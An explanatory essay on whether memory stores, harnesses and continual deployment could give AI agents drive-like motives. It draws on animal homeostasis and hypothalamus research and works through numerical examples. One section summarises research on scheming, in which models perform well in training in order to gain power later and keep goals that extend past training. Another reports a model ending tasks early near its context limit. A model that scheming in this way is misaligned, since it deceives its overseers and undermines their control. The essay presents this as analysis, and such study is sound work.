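# Do persistent memory and continual deployment give AI systems drive-like motivation?

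## What is a drive, and what lasts in an AI agent between sessions?

In psychology and neuroscience, a drive is an internal state that grows while a need goes unmet, changes what an animal values, and falls when the animal meets the need. Hunger and thirst are the standard examples. A mouse that has gone six hours without food has less stored energy than a mouse that has just eaten, a different mix of hormones in its blood, and a different pattern of activity in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate eating, temperature and much social behaviour. These differences last from one moment to the next, and if the mouse falls asleep without eating, it will be hungrier when it wakes.

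A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such continuity by default. Training sets the billions of numbers that make up the model, and afterwards the same numbers serve every user. Each new conversation starts from those numbers and whatever text the surrounding software supplies. A model that failed at a task yesterday is no keener to finish it today, because nothing from yesterday carries over. Developers have started to change this by adding files of notes that a model can reread, stores of memories about a user, and software that repeatedly runs the model without a person asking. Whether such additions could give an AI system something like hunger depends on what a drive is and on which parts of the system last long enough to hold one.

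### A drive as distance from a set point

The psychologist Clark Hull put drives at the centre of his theory of motivation. In his account, a need is a departure from the body's best state, and the drive connects the need to behaviour that removes it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this idea a mathematical form by combining it with reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In reinforcement learning, the person who builds the model ordinarily sets the reward, such as one point for a pellet of food. Keramati and Gutkin instead compute the reward from the state of the body.

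They start with a list of bodily quantities, such as blood sugar, temperature and water level. Each has a current value h and a set point s, the value at which the body works best. (Homeostasis is the process of keeping such quantities near their set points.) The drive D is the distance between the two:

D = ( |s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The vertical bars take the size of each gap whatever its direction, so a body two degrees too hot counts the same as one two degrees too cold. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive climbs as a gap widens. When both equal 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward from an outcome, such as a meal, is the amount by which it cuts the drive:

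reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the drive depends only on energy, and let n = 4 and m = 2, so the drive equals the square of the shortfall. A snack restores 2 units of energy.

| Shortfall before the snack | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 units | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same snack is worth three times as much to the animal 10 units short as to the one 4 units short. An animal 1 unit short gains nothing, since it ends up 1 unit over, and the snack is a small punishment for a full animal. This result depends on the exponents. If n equaled m, the drive here would be the shortfall itself, and the snack would be worth 2 to any animal with room for it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1, and they cite evidence that real animals fit this choice. When each portion of food takes more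 work than the last, hungrier rats keep working longer before they give up.

Needs also compete, so a drive in this sense changes the value of everything available, including things that don't affect the need itself. If the animal that is 4 units short of energy is also severely thirsty, 10 units short of water on the same scale, the value of the snack drops from 12 to about 1.2, because thirst now makes up most of the total and food does little to reduce it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, list this competition among the main properties of the theory and note that experimenters have observed it in behaviour. Hunger, for example, suppresses sexual behaviour.

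An animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as near to the set point as it can, provided that it discounts, which means giving later rewards somewhat less weight than earlier ones. Keramati and Gutkin prove this, and a short piece of algebra shows why it holds. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the weight shrinks at each step. Adding up the discounted rewards over a long life gives

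D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow. The animal cannot alter D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the drives that come after. Without discounting, the rewards cancel step by step and leave only the difference between the first drive and the last. An animal could then starve for a week, make good the loss with one enormous meal, and lose nothing in the sum.

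Brain recordings give some support to the idea that need changes value. Cone and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons, whose bursts of activity track how far an outcome exceeds expectation, in animals that had learned while short of sodium that a cue predicted salt. The neurons showed a burst at the cue when the animals were tested short of sodium, but not when their sodium was in balance. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) try to explain this result with a simpler version of the theory. Motivation is the desired level of a resource minus the current level, and the value of an outcome is roughly motivation times the amount received. In their simulation, the learned value of the cue is identical in both tests, and only the motivation that multiplies it differs, at 2 in the depleted animal and 0.2 in the nearly balanced one. So what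 an animal has learned and what it needs now are separate quantities. A language model learns plenty from training, but something else would have to supply a current need.

What teaches an animal can also differ from what satisfies it. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an old experiment in which thirsty animals could press a key for water. One group received the water by mouth, and another received the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The mouth group quickly took up pressing the key and then slowed as its thirst faded, while the tube group never took up pressing it. Yet when the experimenters combined the two routes in different proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount of water, whatever the mix. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the taste of water gives the brain an early estimate of how much good the water will do, and that the animal learns from this estimate,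 while its thirst falls only with the water its body actually receives.

Hunger grows because the body burns energy all day, which pulls h away from s between meals. Neither formula describes this process. The formulas also assume that h is available to read at every moment, which is a modest assumption for an animal.

### What holds the state in a brain

Part of the state is in ordinary physiology, such as fat stores, blood sugar and hormones, which change over hours. But the brain also holds states of its own. AgRP neurons, a group of hunger cells in the hypothalamus, become more active as an animal goes without food. They fall quiet as soon as the animal detects food, before it has eaten, so something else must keep it eating. Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, found that stimulating these cells in mice for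 one minute before food was available was enough to raise later eating. With longer stimulation the effect built up over 30 to 60 minutes, until the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. A follow-up, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, traced the lasting part of the effect to one signalling molecule, neuropeptide Y. Mice whose AgRP neurons could not release it no longer ate in response to the stimulation, and restoring it in those neurons alone brought the response back. Hunger can thus outlast the firing that produced it by tens of minutes.

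The most detailed work on how neurons hold such a state concerns aggression and uses the idea of a line attractor. The joint activity of a hundred neurons can be represented as a single point moving through a space. If the network has a line attractor, that space contains a line along which the point barely moves when no input arrives. When input pushes the point along the line, it stays near its new position, but a push away from the line quickly dies out and the point returns to roughly where it was. The network in effect stores one number, the point's position along the line. In biological networks, this number decays slowly. The time constant is the time the activity takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. With a time constant of 100 seconds, about a twentieth remains after five minutes.

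Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, studied neurons in the hypothalamus that carry an oestrogen receptor. Earlier experiments had shown that activating these cells with light makes a male mouse attack and that silencing them stops an attack, yet very few of them fire specifically during attacks. Nair's team used recordings from six mice during encounters with other mice, in which a miniature microscope on each animal's head had picked up the calcium signals that accompany neural firing. They fitted a statistical model that summarises the whole population's activity in seven or eight numbers and estimates how fast each would fade without input. One had a time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than the rest.

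This slow quantity tracked how far a fight had escalated. On a normalised scale it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 during attack. It held its level in the pauses between bouts of fighting. The phase of neural activity in which attacks happened lasted about 80 seconds on average, whereas a single bout of attack lasted about 5 seconds. After the experimenters removed the intruder, the activity declined over tens of seconds. When they introduced a second intruder 30 to 60 seconds after removing the first, the activity moved sharply off the line and then returned to almost the same point. Across 14 mice, those with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77, so one measure statistically accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other).

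Nair and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a model to recordings cannot show whether these neurons generate the slow activity or only receive it from elsewhere. A later reanalysis, *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, applied a different kind of model to the recording of one mouse (104 neurons, just under six minutes) and also found dynamics like those of a line attractor. This makes it less likely that the first result was an artefact of the method, but it doesn't show whether these neurons generate the activity.

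To answer this, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, stimulated chosen individual neurons. This requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting, so the team recorded from nine mice while they watched other mice fight. Watching engages much the same cells as fighting, and about 70 per cent of the neurons behind the slow activity were common to both. The team picked out the five neurons in each mouse that contributed most to the slow dimension and removed the fighting mice. Then they stimulated those five cells with light for 2 seconds at a time, 20 seconds apart.

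In eight mice, activity rose with each pulse and declined so slowly that it was still above its starting level when the next pulse came. It levelled off after the third pulse, so there is a limit to how far activity can move along the line. When the team instead stimulated five neurons belonging to a fast dimension, in seven mice, activity returned to baseline every time. Stimulating randomly chosen cells changed activity in neither dimension. Activity also accumulated in slow-dimension neurons that the light had not touched, which points to connections among them. A computer model of the circuit could reproduce the observed persistence and density of connections only if it included slow chemical signalling, on the order of 20 seconds, rather than fast synapses alone. These results are good evidence that the circuit stores its input, but weaker evidence about motivation, since the stimulation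 caused no visible change in the mice's behaviour.

In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, two slow-acting signalling molecules, in the same group of neurons in adult mice. The line attractor disappeared, persistent activity fell, and the mice attacked less. The cells' overall activity and their response to particular behaviours dropped only slightly, so the persistence itself seems to matter for fighting, although losing these receptors may well have other effects.

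The same kind of state appears in mating. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, recorded from neurons in the corresponding part of the hypothalamus in 15 female mice as they mated. Activity along one slow dimension, with a time constant of about 111 seconds, climbed across successive bouts of mating, peaked just before the male ejaculated, and dropped straight afterwards. Pauses between bouts ordinarily last about 14 seconds. To test a longer gap, the team used light to trigger a defensive state in the male, which stopped him from approaching for one to five minutes. In four females, the activity still stayed high for minutes. It barely rose when the male was active but the female was unreceptive, so it did not simply track physical contact.

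Liu and colleagues then followed four females through the oestrous cycle, the four-to-five-day hormonal cycle that determines when a female mouse will mate. They found the line attractor only on receptive days, judging by the ratio of the slowest time constant to the next slowest. The slowest was nearly four times as long on receptive days, and the two were almost equal on unreceptive days. Removing the ovaries abolished the attractor, and hormone injections restored it. In a separate set of 50 sessions, average activity along the slow dimension correlated with the share of time the female spent accepting the male (r² = 0.62).

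Activity on the line builds and fades over minutes, while hormones, which change over days, determine whether the line exists. An animal's motive at a given moment depends on both, and neither resets when an encounter ends.

Lasting motives may not all have this form. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* reports that stimulating one type of neuron left fruit flies in an aggressive state for minutes. The state had no outward sign until the flies had an opportunity to act on it, and the neurons that triggered it did not stay active. Where in the fly this state is maintained is still unknown. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind the mouse studies, says only that approximate line attractors "may" encode how intense an internal state is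 and how long it lasts.

### The four marks of a drive

In these cases, a drive builds up, outlasts its trigger, affects many choices at once, and subsides when satisfied. Together, these features give a test for drives that also applies to systems without neurons.

The evidence that drives build up is the strongest. The effect of stimulating hunger cells grows over most of an hour, and activity in the aggression and mating circuits rises from bout to bout. This buildup distinguishes a drive from a fixed preference. Someone who likes jazz does not like it more with each hour without music, at least not in the way that a person gets hungrier. A drive also differs from a reflex because it outlasts its trigger. Some state persists in the mouse that stays aroused while the male is out of action, or that resumes a fight at the level where it left off.

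The clearest experiment on how broadly a drive affects behaviour is in Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*. They took food away from virgin female mice, which normally ignore pups or look after them, and many of the hungry mice attacked pups instead. The proportion rose with the time since the last food, levelled off at around 60 per cent after three hours, and fell once the mice could eat again. Activating the AgRP neurons in well-fed mice had the same effect. Cao's team found no sign that the mice took the pups for food, since AgRP neurons quieten at signs of a meal but became more active when the mice investigated a pup. Hunger had altered a choice unrelated to eating. It did not affect all choices equally, however. Hungry mice were no more likely than fed ones to attack prey or adult intruders, and the chance of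 attacking pups varied from 32 per cent to 70 per cent with the stage of the oestrous cycle.

A drive subsides when it is satisfied, so a motive that only grows, or that stays at full strength after reaching its goal, doesn't qualify. This is clearest in the theory, where the reward for more food turns negative once the body passes its set point. The experiments show the same pattern: the mating signal drops after ejaculation, animals stop drinking at the same total intake by either route, and hungry mice mostly leave pups alone again once they have eaten.

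The four marks help distinguish drives from things that resemble them. A thermostat responds to a gap that grows and then closes, but the gap affects only the decision whether to run the heating. An entry on a to-do list is a saved record of a goal. It can last for years and may influence many decisions, but its pressure doesn't grow unless something tracks the delay. A chess program has a goal fixed in advance, checkmate, which it pursues with the same strength in every game. A drive is a state that grows, influences behaviour and fades when satisfied. An AI system could have any of these without the others. When a motive in an AI system shows all four marks, it can fairly be called "drive-like motivation". The term implies nothing about whether the system feels anything.

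### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as running programs, searching the web, editing files and sending messages. An agent that looks after a small shop's website might answer customers' emails, fix broken pages and update prices. Whether information can last from Monday to Tuesday depends on which part of the agent stores it.

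| Part | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything the model learned in training | Until the developer trains the model further or replaces it |
| Context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends, or until older text has to make room |
| Scratchpad | The model's working notes | As long as the context, unless something saves it |
| Memory store | Notes, facts and plans from earlier sessions | Until someone, or some program, deletes or rewrites them |
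| Harness | Schedules, counters, standing instructions, permissions | As long as its operators keep running it |
| Outside world | Sent emails, altered files, unfinished work | On its own terms, whatever happens to the agent |

The weights are the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds to any input. They resemble the learned value of the salt cue in the dopamine experiments. Training may well give a model a strong tendency to finish what it starts, but that tendency is equally strong in every copy of the model, no matter how long it has been working or for whom. The model can act as if it were more eager at one moment than another only if its input differs.

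The context window is the text that a model can read at one time, including its own earlier output. A model writes its answer in small pieces and uses everything in the window so far to produce each one. Software usually stores the intermediate results of this calculation to save time, but in the standard design they can be recomputed from the weights and the text. Within one session, then, the text in the window is the shop agent's record of its recent past. If the agent has tried to repair the checkout page four times, it can take those attempts into account because they are recorded there.

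Many models also write working notes, called a scratchpad, before or between their actions to plan and check themselves. An agent might note that the checkout fault is probably in the payment code and that it should look there first. The note is lost when the session ends unless something copies it elsewhere.

A session is one continuous run of a model on one context, which the system discards afterwards unless something saves it. A reset starts a new session with the same weights and none of the earlier context. After a reset, the shop agent can learn of the four attempts only through carried state, meaning anything one session changes that can affect behaviour in a later one.

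The most obvious state that lasts between sessions is a memory store, which consists of files or a database outside the model that the agent writes to in one session and reads from in another. If the agent saves "checkout still broken, customers complaining" on Monday evening, the note has an effect on Tuesday only if the agent looks it up or the software inserts it into the context. A mouse's hormones, by contrast, act on the animal whether or not it attends to them.

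The harness is the ordinary software around the model that calls it, gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it runs. It is the only part of the agent that can run while the model does not. It can count hours since the last successful sale, start a session every ten minutes, or paste a warning at the top of every new context. A programmer could also have it keep a number that rises and falls by a fixed rule and show it to the model, and researchers have built agents with artificial needs of this sort.

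Some of what lasts between sessions is also outside the agent. A backlog of unanswered emails grows overnight and shrinks as the agent answers them, much as an energy deficit grows while unmet and falls when met. But the backlog isn't guaranteed to affect the agent's behaviour. An agent that checks the inbox first will find the whole backlog, while one whose instructions never mention the inbox will work as if it were empty. Even a long backlog doesn't automatically change how the agent values other tasks.

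The parts of the agent that last between sessions mostly hold records, and the part that computes keeps nothing from a session after it ends. In the mouse, the same tissue both holds the record and computes, because the neurons that shape the next action are still active from the last minute.

### Sessions and training episodes

A session is easily confused with an episode, which in reinforcement learning is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. Developers use reinforcement learning to shape models after the initial training on text. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Only consequences within the episode can count towards the score.

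An episode and a session often coincide. For example, a model gets one maths problem in a fresh context, answers it, and receives a score, and then the context is deleted. But one episode could contain five sessions if a developer trained the shop agent on a week of simulated work, with a reset every evening, a memory store that survives the resets, and a single score on Friday for the week's sales. An episode can also be much shorter than a session, as when a model trained on tasks of a few minutes works for many hours in one session after its release.

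Where a training episode ends affects the habits that the model learns. Suppose that writing a careful note on Monday evening loses the agent 1 point, because it takes time from other work, and gains it 5 points on Tuesday, because the next session starts in the right place. If the episode ends on Monday, only the loss counts, and training discourages careful notes. If the episode runs through Tuesday, the note gains 4 points overall, and training encourages it. The sessions, notes and resets are the same in both cases. The model brings different habits to every later session only because the rewards were added up over a different span.

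After release, an agent usually has sessions but no episodes, because no reward arrives and its weights no longer change. An animal keeps learning from reward throughout the life in which it gets hungry, and the sum it maximises in Keramati and Gutkin's model runs across every meal and every night's sleep. If a language model's training rewarded it for looking after long-term outcomes, that leaves a disposition in its weights. But the text that opens the next session still has to tell it about any particular shortfall, such as a checkout page that has been down since Monday.

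## Does a motive that builds up need stored state?

Some aims last from one session to the next without any memory, and some records exist in places that nobody built to store them, so a new session may need less from earlier ones than it seems.

1. A motive that builds up makes present behaviour depend on past events. An agent whose need has gone unmet for ten days behaves differently, in the same surroundings, from an agent whose need arose today.
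2. What a model produces depends only on its weights and its input.
3. A reset discards the earlier context.

After a reset, past events can affect behaviour only if they have changed the weights or the new session's input.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about weights and input. Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so two runs on identical input can differ. But the random draws have no connection with last week's events. Given the same weights and input, every possible answer is exactly as likely after ten failed sessions as after ten successful ones. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a design for agents that operate company software. The paper defines the agent's memory context as the history so far plus whatever the software retrieves from long-term storage, and treats it as a sufficient statistic, meaning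 a summary that leaves out nothing relevant. In this model, the agent cannot act on an earlier event that has left no trace in the memory context.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as its context window neared its limit, a tendency some people call "context anxiety". Anthropic responded by adding context resets to the agent's harness. That remedy makes sense if the trigger was in the text the model was reading. A memory store, such as the directory of files in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, is the simplest way to change what the model reads in its next session.

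### What the agent has to save

Let D be the strength of a motive. It starts at zero, and each session in which the need goes unmet changes it by this rule:

D(t+1) = 0.9 × D(t) + 1

At each update, the agent keeps nine tenths of the motive's old level and adds 1. The motive loses some of its strength each time, much as activity in the mouse's aggression circuit fades between fights. It can never pass 10, because at that level the agent loses as much as it adds.

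| Sessions with the need unmet | D if carried over | D if reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 1 |

The agent that resets still has a motive, at a strength of 1, but it has the first day's motive ten times over.

An agent could get from 1 to 6.5 by saving D at the end of each session, but it could also save only a count of unmet sessions. Every unmet session adds the same amount, so the level after n of them is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). If sessions run once a day, the harness can save the date on which the agent last met the need and subtract it from today's date to get n. The saved date stays the same until the need is met again, while the computed level rises because the current date advances.

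This shortcut fails when the input varies. Suppose D rises by the number of customer complaints about the checkout instead of by 1. Ten complaints in the first session and none afterwards leave D at 3.9 after ten sessions. One complaint in each session leaves it at 6.5, and ten complaints in the last session leave it at 10. All three cases have the same number of sessions and the same total number of complaints, so those two figures aren't enough to recover D. The agent has to keep D itself or a log of the complaints with their dates.

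Saving D is enough because the next level depends only on the current level and the new complaints. The log takes more space, but if the developer later decides that the motive should halve at each session instead of losing a tenth, the harness can recalculate D from the log, which it couldn't do from the old value of D alone. The log can also omit old complaints with little effect on D, since a complaint counts for less than 1 per cent of its original weight after 44 sessions.

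### The outside world as a store

An agent may not need to save anything if its surroundings hold the record. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give the everyday examples of tying a string round a finger and putting a book by the door to remember to take it to work. They apply the same idea to reinforcement-learning agents that respond only to their current observation. In one test problem, a cart has to drive to a loading point, pick up a load and bring it back, but it cannot observe whether it is loaded. At one spot on the route it should go right when empty and left when full. The spot looks the same in both cases, so no fixed rule from observation to action works reliably.

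Peshkin and colleagues add one bit of external memory, which the cart can set or clear and which is included in its next observation. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and clears it at the loading point, so it can solve the problem by going right while the bit is set and left while it is clear. The rule still has no memory of its own, but its input now includes information about the past.

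One bit can record that something happened, but not how long ago or how often. The same limit applies to a more general account by Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some different observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees a folded corner, she can be certain that she has seen the page unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact has a shorter version, with at least one observation fewer, that is just as informative about what comes next. In symbols, if H is the history, H′ the shorter version and O the next observation, then

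I(O; H) = I(O; H′)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A folded corner can therefore stand in for a memory. But it looks the same whether the reader stopped last night or last year, so nobody could work out from the fold alone how long the book has gone unread. A motive that builds up needs a trace that varies with time or quantity, such as a dated entry or a growing pile.

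Martin and colleagues also tested simple reinforcement-learning agents that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid while seeing only the cells around them. When they made the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 adjustable weights for each action collected more reward than an agent with 64 and no visible path. Helpful surroundings can evidently make up for a smaller agent. This is only indirect evidence about memory, because the experimenters drew the path, and fixed landmarks that did not record any behaviour also helped some agents.

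In the experiment that comes closest to memory, the agent automatically left a fading trail wherever it went. Agents earned reward only for reaching the goal, not for leaving or following a trail. At one of the five agent sizes, the trail helped enough for the agent to match a larger one without a trail, by the team's statistical test. At another size, the evidence was weaker and missed the usual threshold. This is limited evidence that an agent can come to benefit from its own traces without being designed to.

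Developers of language-model agents deliberately rely on such traces. On a coding project at Anthropic, each agent started in a fresh software container with no context and spent considerable time working out the state of the project. The engineer therefore instructed the agents to keep extensive README files and update progress files often. Half-finished work, such as a failing test or an abandoned draft, can have the same effect unintentionally by giving the next session something to react to.

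Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *Artificial Id*, a proposal for giving AI agents an internal drive, that an agent whose model never changes can still alter the environment that supplies its later input. This is compatible with the argument, because the past still affects the agent through its input. The examples do, however, refute the stronger claim that an agent needs a memory store of its own.

Customers fill the shop agent's inbox, but it still counts as carried state because how full it is on Wednesday depends on whether Tuesday's session answered anything. It can also hold everything the accumulator requires. Forty unanswered messages might mean four days of neglect or one busy morning, and the dates on the messages show which. The inbox is also more reliable than a saved note about a broken checkout, because it shrinks as the agent works through it, while the note can stay in a file long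 after someone has repaired the page.

### Urgency that each session works out afresh

Someone could accept that a record has to persist between sessions but deny that the motive does. If the harness saves only the date the checkout broke, the file is the same on the tenth day as on the first. In each session, the agent reads the date, works out how long the page has been down, and arrives at a level of urgency that disappears when the session ends. On this view, the agent forms the motive anew each session from a stored fact.

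That description is accurate, and it corrects the conclusion. The agent has to store enough information to determine the motive's current level, but it need not store the level itself. Within a session, the difference doesn't affect behaviour. If the figure 6.5 appears in the context in the same words, each possible response from the model has the same probability whether the harness kept 6.5 on disk overnight or calculated it a moment ago.

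A harness that applies the formula is more reliable than the model's own judgment, because it will get 6.5 every time. If the model has to judge how pressing a ten-day-old fault is, the result depends on its training and on everything else in the context. It might treat the fault as an emergency, or it might take the age of the note as a sign that the owner has decided to live with the problem. A saved date therefore produces a growing motive only when combined with a rule that turns age into urgency. That rule can be part of the harness, or training can have built it into the weights. If it is in the weights, the arrangement resembles van Swieten and Bogacz's model of the salt experiments, in which a current need multiplies a fixed learned value, except that here the need arrives as text.

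A motive that each session rebuilds correctly can show the four marks of a drive as well as one that persists, because the marks concern behaviour and an agent doesn't behave between sessions. Hunger may still differ in kind, because it exists at every moment between meals without anyone calculating it. One practical difference is that a hungry mouse may wake early to look for food, while a date in a file cannot start a session by itself.

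### Goals fixed in the weights

Some aims need no record because training has fixed them in the weights, so they are present in every session. Such an aim can even extend further into the future than the training that produced it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how this might happen, as part of a study of whether models might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the stretch of time after an action over which training directly punishes the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this episode can't be longer than six months, because no update to the weights can reflect anything that happens afterwards. He uses the term to distinguish this period from whatever unit the developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation.

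Training a model with a reset every night could teach it to provide for the next day, even if nobody intended that. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Developers who treat each day as a separate episode might expect the agent to learn to take the point. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, did learn this. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave the points away almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm did not count rewards from later days. Carlsmith's explanation is that Q-learning estimates an action's value from the average reward that has come with it. An agent that usually gives will usually start the day with 10 points from the day before, and these points raise the average for giving.

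Training might also produce a longer-term goal without encouraging it. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could acquire the goal of collecting coins within that time or over all time. Both goals receive the same reward as long as they lead to the same actions in training. In favour of the longer-term goal, Carlsmith points out that goals don't come with time limits by default, so making a model indifferent to what happens after the deadline may take extra work. He adds that models may measure time in steps, clicks or pieces of text, and a limit in those units need not match any fixed length of calendar time.

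There are also reasons to expect the shorter goal, because training gives the longer one no direct support and penalises it whenever it reduces reward within the episode. For example, a model given five minutes for a maths problem might spend them writing an appeal for someone to solve it within the next century. It would score badly, and training would make such behaviour less likely. Developers can deliberately set up choices like this, although Carlsmith expects this to work less well once a model understands its training and can recognise the purpose of these choices. These arguments don't establish how often real training leads to either kind of goal, which is an empirical question.

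A goal fixed in the weights can connect sessions that share no memory. A model could set coins aside in Monday's session and use them in Thursday's, because the same weights give it the same goal in both. The store of coins grows, but under the same conditions the model pursues coins as hard in the tenth session as in the first. A motive that builds up would be stronger in the tenth session if the model had failed to get coins in the first nine.

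An experimenter could tell a fixed goal from an accumulated motive by deleting the agent's notes and restoring its surroundings to how they were on the first day. A fixed goal would keep its full strength, while an accumulated motive would drop to its starting level, from 6.5 to 1 in the worked example. Observation alone could mislead. An agent with the fixed goal of answering every message within a week will hurry more over a six-day-old message than over a new one. An observer could easily mistake the extra effort for a desire growing inside the model, when the goal is the same and only the message's age has changed.

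### Why carried state is not enough

The objections still allow a narrower claim. A motive cannot build up across sessions without carried state, whether in saved files, traces in the outside world or altered weights, though an aim can last without it. Carried state also does not amount to a drive. The experiment in Shkolnikov's paper illustrates this well, although he uses the experiment for a different purpose.

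He simulated an organism in a dish, with a body that a series of tiny controllers took turns steering. Each controller that used sensors consisted of twenty adjustable numbers. Every controller had a clock that ran down, twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock ran out, a mutated copy of one of the surviving controllers took over the same body, which kept its position and speed. The system therefore had state that outlasted each controller, and its clock was rather like a store of energy. But the controllers never received the clock as an input, so given the same sensor readings, a controller steered the same way whether it had just taken over or was about to expire.

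Even so, the population became better at staying near food, because controllers that stayed there lasted longer and left more copies. Shkolnikov calls the outcome a drive, meaning any influence that determines whether behaviour continues, stops or changes. No controller had a drive in the narrower sense of a state that grows with an unmet need and influences behaviour. He also notes that the experiment did not test whether anything persists from one task to the next.

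A shop agent could have the same gap. The number of days without a sale might climb in a log file for a month, but if the harness never put that number into the context, the agent would act the same in its thirtieth session as in its first. Even when the number reaches the model, it amounts to a drive only if it changes how the agent weighs its other tasks and stops having that effect once sales resume.

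## What can build up within a single session?

During a session, the shop agent needs no log file because its failed repairs and the complaints it has read are still in its context. A long session therefore accumulates more unresolved problems than a short one. But a longer record does not by itself create a stronger motive, and some effects of a long context on a model are closer to habit than to need.

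### How a transformer keeps track of its past

Claude, GPT, Gemini and most other language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called activations and revises it in many layers. The final activations at the newest token determine the probabilities for the next one. The model then starts its next computation from that new token, not from where the last computation ended, whereas activity in a mouse's brain can continue from its previous state.

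The link to the past is attention. In every layer, the model derives three shorter lists from each token's activations: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then combines the values in those proportions:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

A query works rather like a search, and the values are like the results it returns. Software stores the keys and values to save time. Once the model has computed them for a token, they don't change unless the text before that token does.

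This can imitate a state that rises and falls. Suppose the shop agent's context holds ten messages, and the message reporting a failed test gets three times the weight of an ordinary message whenever the agent decides what to do next. Then a test passes, and the message reporting it gets 36 times the ordinary weight.

| Messages in the context | Share of attention on failures |
|---|---|
| 1 failure, 9 ordinary | 3 out of 12, or 25% |
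| 4 failures, 6 ordinary | 12 out of 18, or 67% |
| The same ten, plus the success | 12 out of 54, or 22% |

The share rises with the failures and falls after the success, although the model recalculates it at every token and keeps no running total. Real models use many sets of queries and keys at once, and training sets the weights, so the example shows only that the design allows build-up and relief.

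Activity in the mouse's aggression circuit fades by itself within minutes, but the attention keys a language model stores do not fade with time. A fourth failure in a session has as much influence after an hour's pause as after a second, and it loses influence only when newer text competes with it for attention.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A real model could also keep some quantity active from token to token. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

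To measure emotion concepts inside the model, they first listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character has the emotion but the text never names it. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged its activations over each story from the fiftieth token on, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a direction in activation space, which they call an emotion vector. They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, to make the vectors less sensitive to unrelated features of the text.

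An emotion's strength at a token is how strongly the activations there point along its vector. This measure responds to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol and asks for more, the "terrified" vector is stronger for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, though the messages differ by only one digit.

The vectors were mainly local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase rather than a character's lasting mood. During the user's message they mostly follow the user's emotion, and during the reply they follow the assistant's. Their strength just before the reply predicts the reply's tone better (r = 0.87) than their strength at the end of the user's message does (r = 0.59). Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), adds that when Claude writes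 a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions for a while and may return to Claude's own at the end.

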